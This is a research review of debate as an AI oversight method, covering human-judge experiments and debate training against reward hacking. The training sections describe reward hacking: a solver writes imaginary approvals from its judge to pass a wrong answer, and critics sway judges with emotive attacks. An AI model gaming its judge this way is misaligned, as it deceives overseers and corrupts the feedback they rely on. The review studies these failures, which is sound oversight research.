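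The consultant again argued for the wrong answer about half the time. According to Rahman and colleagues' breakdown, judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the right answer and 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If those rates held, judges would be as accurate with a consultant that argued for the right answer on 70% of claims as they were with debates. A model free to choose its own side might well argue for the right answer more often than that. The experiment therefore shows that debate protects people from an adviser assigned to mislead them half the time, but it doesn't show that debate is better than an ordinary adviser.

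### Technologies people know little about

The October 2026 paper by Carro and colleagues, discussed in the previous section for its experiments with model judges, also reports five experiments with human judges, who made 507 judgments in all. The questions covered ten scientific and technical subjects. One asked whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable.

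In a single session, each participant chose between two statements, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that argued for one statement, and then chose again. In one experiment, the final question was about a different claim on the same subject. In two others, participants also discussed the question in a group.

| Experiment | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
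|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was the only significant one in the table after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). It probably overestimates the usual benefit, because that group started below the 50% expected from guessing. The two discussion experiments also recorded people's answers after the debate but before any discussion. With those answers included, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6% across 324 people, a gain of about 10 percentage points (95% interval roughly 5 to 16). This is good evidence that people improved after reading a debate.

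The evidence that judges improved more with debate than with consultancy is weaker. In the main comparison, 92 people read a debate and 80 talked to a consultant. The debate group's final score was 9 points higher (interval about −6 to 24). It also gained 19 points more (about 2 to 36), but it had started 10 points lower. With all 324 debate readers, who started closer to the consultancy group, the difference in gains falls to 13 points (about −3 to 28) and could be due to chance.

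The groups also differed in effort. The two debaters and the consultant each had three turns of up to 100 words, so a debate could contain 600 words of expert text and a consultancy only 300. Reading the extra 300 words takes a little over a minute at 240 words a minute. However, only the consultancy group could ask questions. Average pay was £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy.

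But more words from the same consultant would probably not have closed the gap, judging by which answers people changed. After consultancy, 18 of the 41 people who had been right switched to the wrong answer, and 16 of the 39 who had been wrong switched to the right one. The consultant therefore moved people toward the wrong answer about as often as toward the right one, as one would expect from an adviser assigned a side without regard to the truth. After debate, only 4 of 38 abandoned a right answer, while 19 of 54 corrected a wrong one. Rahman and colleagues similarly found that judges with mainstream views abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

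People seem to benefit, then, from hearing a case for the answer they already hold when somebody attacks it. That doesn't require the two sides to respond to each other. A double consultancy with 300 words for each statement would match the debate in length and remove only the refutation, but none of these experiments with people included one. A neutral 600-word briefing would be another useful control, because people who know almost nothing about a technology may benefit from any good explanation of it.

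### People compared with models

Carro and colleagues conclude that people correct their judgments through debate but weaker models do not. The contrast is clearest among judges who hold a false belief about the general subject, for example that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. People with such beliefs went from 20.0% to 44.4% after a debate, though this rise was not significant by itself. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to hold such beliefs, went from 13.1% to 8.1%.

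But a model told to answer from a certain viewpoint may only be following instructions. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this problem, since their prompt asked the model both to keep to the belief and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. Without such instructions, the leading models were right at least 84% of the time before reading anything, so they had less to learn than the people. They suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This would explain why people gained more than models, and would mean that debate's benefit depends largely on the material it provides.

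### More judges and more time

Voting among people produced the highest scores. Carro and colleagues used the existing answers to form 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both increases were significant (p = 0.028). The accuracy of weighted votes among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 rose only from 52.5% to 55.3%, which could be chance.

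The weighting contributed little. It raised the number of correct groups by two both before and after the debate, so the gain was 14 groups with or without it. Each group verdict also uses three people's time. A fair comparison would let a single judge spend three times as long, or use the extra people to judge more questions.

The discussion experiment offers some evidence that more time on a question can make people more confident without making them more accurate. After reading a debate, people talked in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes. Their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 on a 100-point scale, but their accuracy did not improve. Consultancy had a similar effect, raising confidence by 16 points without improving accuracy.

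### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

A person working with a model can beat both the person alone and the model alone without noticing any of the model's mistakes. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of about 55. A model answers 70 correctly: 28 of the 40 that the person knows and 42 of the other 60. If the person answers the 40 and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, they score 82. If the model could also answer all of those 40 correctly, it would score 82 alone and the person would add nothing.

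Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suspect that this happened in a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a model outscored both the model and people working alone. They re-analysed the conversations about MMLU questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. If careful questioning had exposed the model's errors, one might expect people to be more accurate after longer conversations.

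The correlation is only suggestive, since people also ask more about hard questions. The explanation also doesn't fit the other half of the 2022 experiment, which used stories too long to read in the five minutes people had. They therefore had few answers of their own to contribute. The length of the conversation was unrelated to accuracy, yet people with a model still outscored the model alone.

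For their experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer unaided. Each of 192 people got four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of the four correctly. Participants scored 55% alone. After chatting with the model for about seven minutes per question, they scored 69%, significantly worse than the 75% they would have got by always accepting its answer. People who read the model's arguments for both options before chatting scored 73%, which was not a significant improvement overall. However, an exploratory analysis found that the arguments did help when the model's answer was wrong.

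Participants received £18.16, and the researchers told half of them about a possible £6 bonus. Knowing about the bonus made no difference to accuracy, but this was a poor test of motivation because the bonus depended on whether another model could learn from a participant's questioning, not on whether the participant answered correctly.

These arguments had only one round, and Recchia and colleagues caution that their results provide little evidence about more elaborate debates. In 2025, they knew of no published test with human judges in which any oversight method had beaten a modern leading model that simply argued for its preferred answer. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026), which Recchia co-authored, examines free-form debate.

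Their second experiment gave people far more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. They earned $17.50 per question, and those in a second wave could earn $15 more for most of their right answers. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. The groups scored 73% with the list and 74% without it, so neither group did better than it would have by always accepting GPT-4's answer. After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong.

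Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. The group was small and its scores ranged from 50% to 90%, but the average suggests that 20 minutes of searching may help about as much as GPT-4's advice. An experiment on debate therefore also needs a group that spends the same time looking things up without an adviser.

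## Is debate training better, or only more training?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train models, but most of the experiments described so far used it only to reach a verdict. In debate training, a model writes an answer, a copy of the model attacks that answer, and both are trained on a judge's verdict. Developers would deploy only the model that writes the first answer, so the extra compute goes into training. A trained model can do better for reasons other than having an opponent, such as longer or slower training, or a judge that had more to read.

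### How a model learns to please its judge

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, each answer receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A program can score mathematics or code, but not an essay or a research plan, so developers increasingly use another model as the judge. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

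Training of this kind reinforces whatever the judge approves, including wrong answers that look right. A model is reward hacking when it raises its reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge approves 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. The model then learns to write more convincingly, and the judge approves 69 right answers and 25 wrong ones. The approval rate has risen from 72% to 94%, but accuracy is still 70%.

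The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones:

$$\text{MCC} = (A_R - A_W)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

The judge approves a share A<sub>R</sub> of the right answers and a share A<sub>W</sub> of the wrong ones. A share p of all answers are right, and the judge approves a share q of all answers. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for a judge that guesses. In the example, it falls from 0.61 to 0.29.

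### The main experiment

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train. By itself, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems, which were held back from training. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was the weaker model for most of the run.

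In the baseline, the model acted as a solver. The judge voted eight times on whether its final answer was right, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In debate, the same model also acted as a critic under a different prompt. It read the solution and wrote a critique of up to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, before the judge voted. The solver again received the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the remaining share. One further run rewarded the solver using the true answers, to show what the model could achieve with a reliable reward.

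| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution (baseline) | 3 | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique (debate) | 4 | 74.7% | Holds |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% | Holds |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers. The judge's MCC fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer in debate.

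The baseline's solver learned to add comments in the voice of the judge or the critic, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile in order, one at a time, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is typed before lunch, and the solver had to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. It answered 128, wrote imaginary approvals from the judge and the critic, and added "Easy win". The judge accepted the answer. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or may receive it after typing some of the others. Solvers trained with debate still took shortcuts, but did not learn to write comments as the judge or the critic.

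Debate's two-point lead in peak accuracy is less certain than it looks. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was higher, but acknowledge that this is too high because it treats several answers to the same question as independent. If the data contained a quarter as much independent information as they assumed, the probability would be about 93%. They also used each run's best point, which favours runs whose accuracy stays high over runs that rise and soon fall, because staying high gives more chances of a lucky score.

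The evidence that debate kept accuracy from falling is stronger. Preventing that fall also matters more in practice, because a developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

### More training, or slower training?

More training can't explain the result. Debate took more steps to reach its peak and used extra compute to write critiques, but extra steps made the baseline worse. The baseline's 72.6% is its best score at any stage of training, selected using the true answers. In a related result from 2024, Arnesen and colleagues found that training debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy, while training single consultants to persuade did not.

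Slower training is a more plausible alternative. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes a model, and Kenton and colleagues made it four times lower in debate to keep the two-player training stable. Only about half of each batch trained the solver, and the rest trained the critic, so each step gave the solver roughly an eighth as much training as in the baseline.

In the simplest version of this explanation, debate trains the solver the same way as the baseline, only more slowly. A full debate run would take the solver as far as the baseline got in 12.5% of its run, or 25% if only the learning rate matters. Impersonating the judge became routine in the baseline around 30% of the way through its run, so a slowed baseline might finish before it hacked the judge much.

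If debate only slowed training down, it would not raise peak accuracy, and accuracy should start to fall soon after the peak. With debate, the peak appeared higher, and accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. But the higher peak is uncertain, and a lower learning rate can change what a model learns as well as how fast it learns.

During baseline training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, while in debate the judge continued to work through the solution step by step. This could be a benefit of the critique, since a specific objection gives the judge something to check. It could also mean that the baseline would have performed better if the judge had kept writing long evaluations.

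Kenton and colleagues report no baseline run with the lower learning rate, the smaller share of each batch, or extra text for the judge. Their other variations provide some indirect evidence.

### Taking the debate apart

The result is unlikely to come from the judge having more text to read. Runs with word limits of 50, 100 and 150 had similar peaks and training curves. In another test, the judge read two solutions and chose the better one. This gave it more text than a solution with a short critique, yet the solver hacked the judge faster than in a baseline with the same number of judgments. But choosing between solutions is a different task from checking one, so this test does not isolate the effect of length.

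Without a word limit, the critic wrote much longer critiques and won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. Debates that could end in a draw did no better than the baseline. If these preliminary runs used the same slow training as the successful ones, slow training was not enough to make debate work, though it may still have been necessary.

Frozen critics, which receive no training, also gave no benefit over the baseline. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. But a frozen critic doesn't require splitting the batch or lowering the learning rate for a second player. If they trained the solver at normal speed in these runs, they removed both the slow training and the critic's training.

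The prompts' wording seems to matter little. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and others to look for the strongest evidence against every solution, but both learned to attack almost everything. The baseline's solver wrote comments in the voice of Bob, the critic's name in the prompts, so it had apparently received the same warning about an opponent as the solver in debate, but it still hacked the judge.

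Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave an untrained judge most of debate's benefit, but they left open whether rebuttals help during training. Kenton and colleagues also tested a rebuttal from the solver. With the normal judge, it made no difference. When they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, a critique helped, and a critique followed by a rebuttal helped more.

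The extra turns may have replaced some of the reasoning that the weakened judge could no longer do. Solver accuracy was nearly the same with the weakened judge and a rebuttal as with the normal judge and no rebuttal, so letting the judge reason worked at least as well as adding a turn.

Slower training would also explain why the judge stayed reliable longer in debates with more turns. For each problem, the program trained one randomly chosen turn of the debate. The first solution therefore received all the training in the baseline, half of it when a critique was added, and a third when a rebuttal was added too, so the solver learned to write solutions more slowly in longer debates.

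### When the critic hacks the judge

In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge by condemning solutions in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. As Kenton and colleagues point out, the model could already solve most of the problems before training, so Wells and colleagues had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

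Training can raise the solver's accuracy even when the judge is badly misled, because it favours the solutions that score best among several attempts at the same problem. If the judge approves 10% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones, correct solutions still score higher on average. Experimenters should therefore report the judge's reliability and the solver's accuracy separately.

With a weak judge, debate did better than the one-sided baseline but worse than training on true answers. With a stronger judge, there was no clear difference between them. These were single runs, and the experimenters spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts.

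The critics in the two experiments behaved more alike than one would expect from the main results. Even with a word limit, Kenton's critics used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that the critic has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution. They accept that a critic may lie, since only the solver's first answer matters at deployment, but they worry that the word limit may also exclude substantive criticism.

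In *RLAC* (2025), a critic picks one claim that is probably wrong, and an external check decides whether the critic or the writer gets the reward, so the critic can't win by persuasion. On eight-sentence biographies, *RLAC* training raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%, compared with 86.7% for training that checked every fact. It also needed 5.7 times fewer checks. This shows that an adversarial critic can make good use of a limited number of checks, but the method requires a check that the critic can't persuade, which oversight of hard tasks usually lacks.

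In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) compared a more elaborate protocol with simpler methods at matched token and compute budgets, and got a negative result. In this protocol, one agent splits a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates the probability that each is true. The agents learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimates or settled into uninformative exchanges. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn in practice. But they used a model with only one billion parameters, which may also have struggled with passages of several thousand words.

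### Does the critic need training?

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate for oversight, imitated training by selecting among samples. For each problem they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored the results. Picking the solution with the best score stands in for training the solver, and picking the critique that lowers the score most stands in for training the critic. With unlimited samples, the chosen solution would be the one that best survives its strongest critique:

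$$\max_a \min_c J(a,c)$$

Here J is the judge's score for solution a after reading critique c.

The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 28 difficult coding, grid-puzzle and formal-proof problems. On coding, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, a form of reward hacking that occurred without any training. Adding a critic reversed this, but selecting the strongest critiques made almost no further difference to overall accuracy on any of the three kinds of problem.

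Unlike Kenton and colleagues, Gould and colleagues also controlled for compute. They gave the solver extra thinking tokens to match the longest critique and rebuttal. Debate still did better on coding and puzzles, but the extra thinking worked better on proofs.

A follow-up analysis posted with the results may explain why optimising the critic added so little. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques had a large effect, and choosing the harshest critique instead added little more, except on coding problems with rebuttals. Much of the benefit may therefore come from sampling several critiques, which is more like voting than a contest.

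This seems to contradict Kenton's result with frozen critics, but differences in method could explain the discrepancy. Over a long training run, a solver may learn tricks that work on a fixed critic, just as it learns to fool a fixed judge. Selecting among 50 samples can't produce a trick that the original model would almost never try. The instructions may also matter, since Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede, while Kenton's critics often conceded early in training. Finally, 28 problems are too few to detect a small benefit from a better critic.

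### The missing runs

The following runs would separate the critic's adversarial incentive from the other changes.

| Run | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Baseline with the lower learning rate and half of each batch | Whether slower training is enough |
| Critic trained as in debate, but solutions scored without its critiques | Whether practice at criticism improves the solver |
| Judge reads a critique of equal length about another solution | Whether extra text is enough |
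| Frozen critic, with the solver trained as slowly as in debate | Whether the critic has to keep learning |
| Critic rewarded when the judge approves the solution | Whether the critic has to oppose the solver |
| No critic, but more votes or longer reasoning from the judge | Whether the judge could make better use of the compute |

The slowed baseline is the simplest of these and should come first. Scoring solutions without the critiques would be more informative, because it removes only the critiques' influence on the solver's reward and leaves the learning rate, the split batch and the critic's training unchanged. Each run needs several repetitions, since two runs with identical settings can differ by as much as the two-point difference at issue.

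Experimenters should plot accuracy against how far the model has moved from its starting point, as well as against training steps. A common measure of this distance is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the trained and original models give to the same text. If debate training gives higher accuracy than the baseline at the same distance, the critic has changed what the model learns, but if the accuracy is the same, debate has only slowed training.
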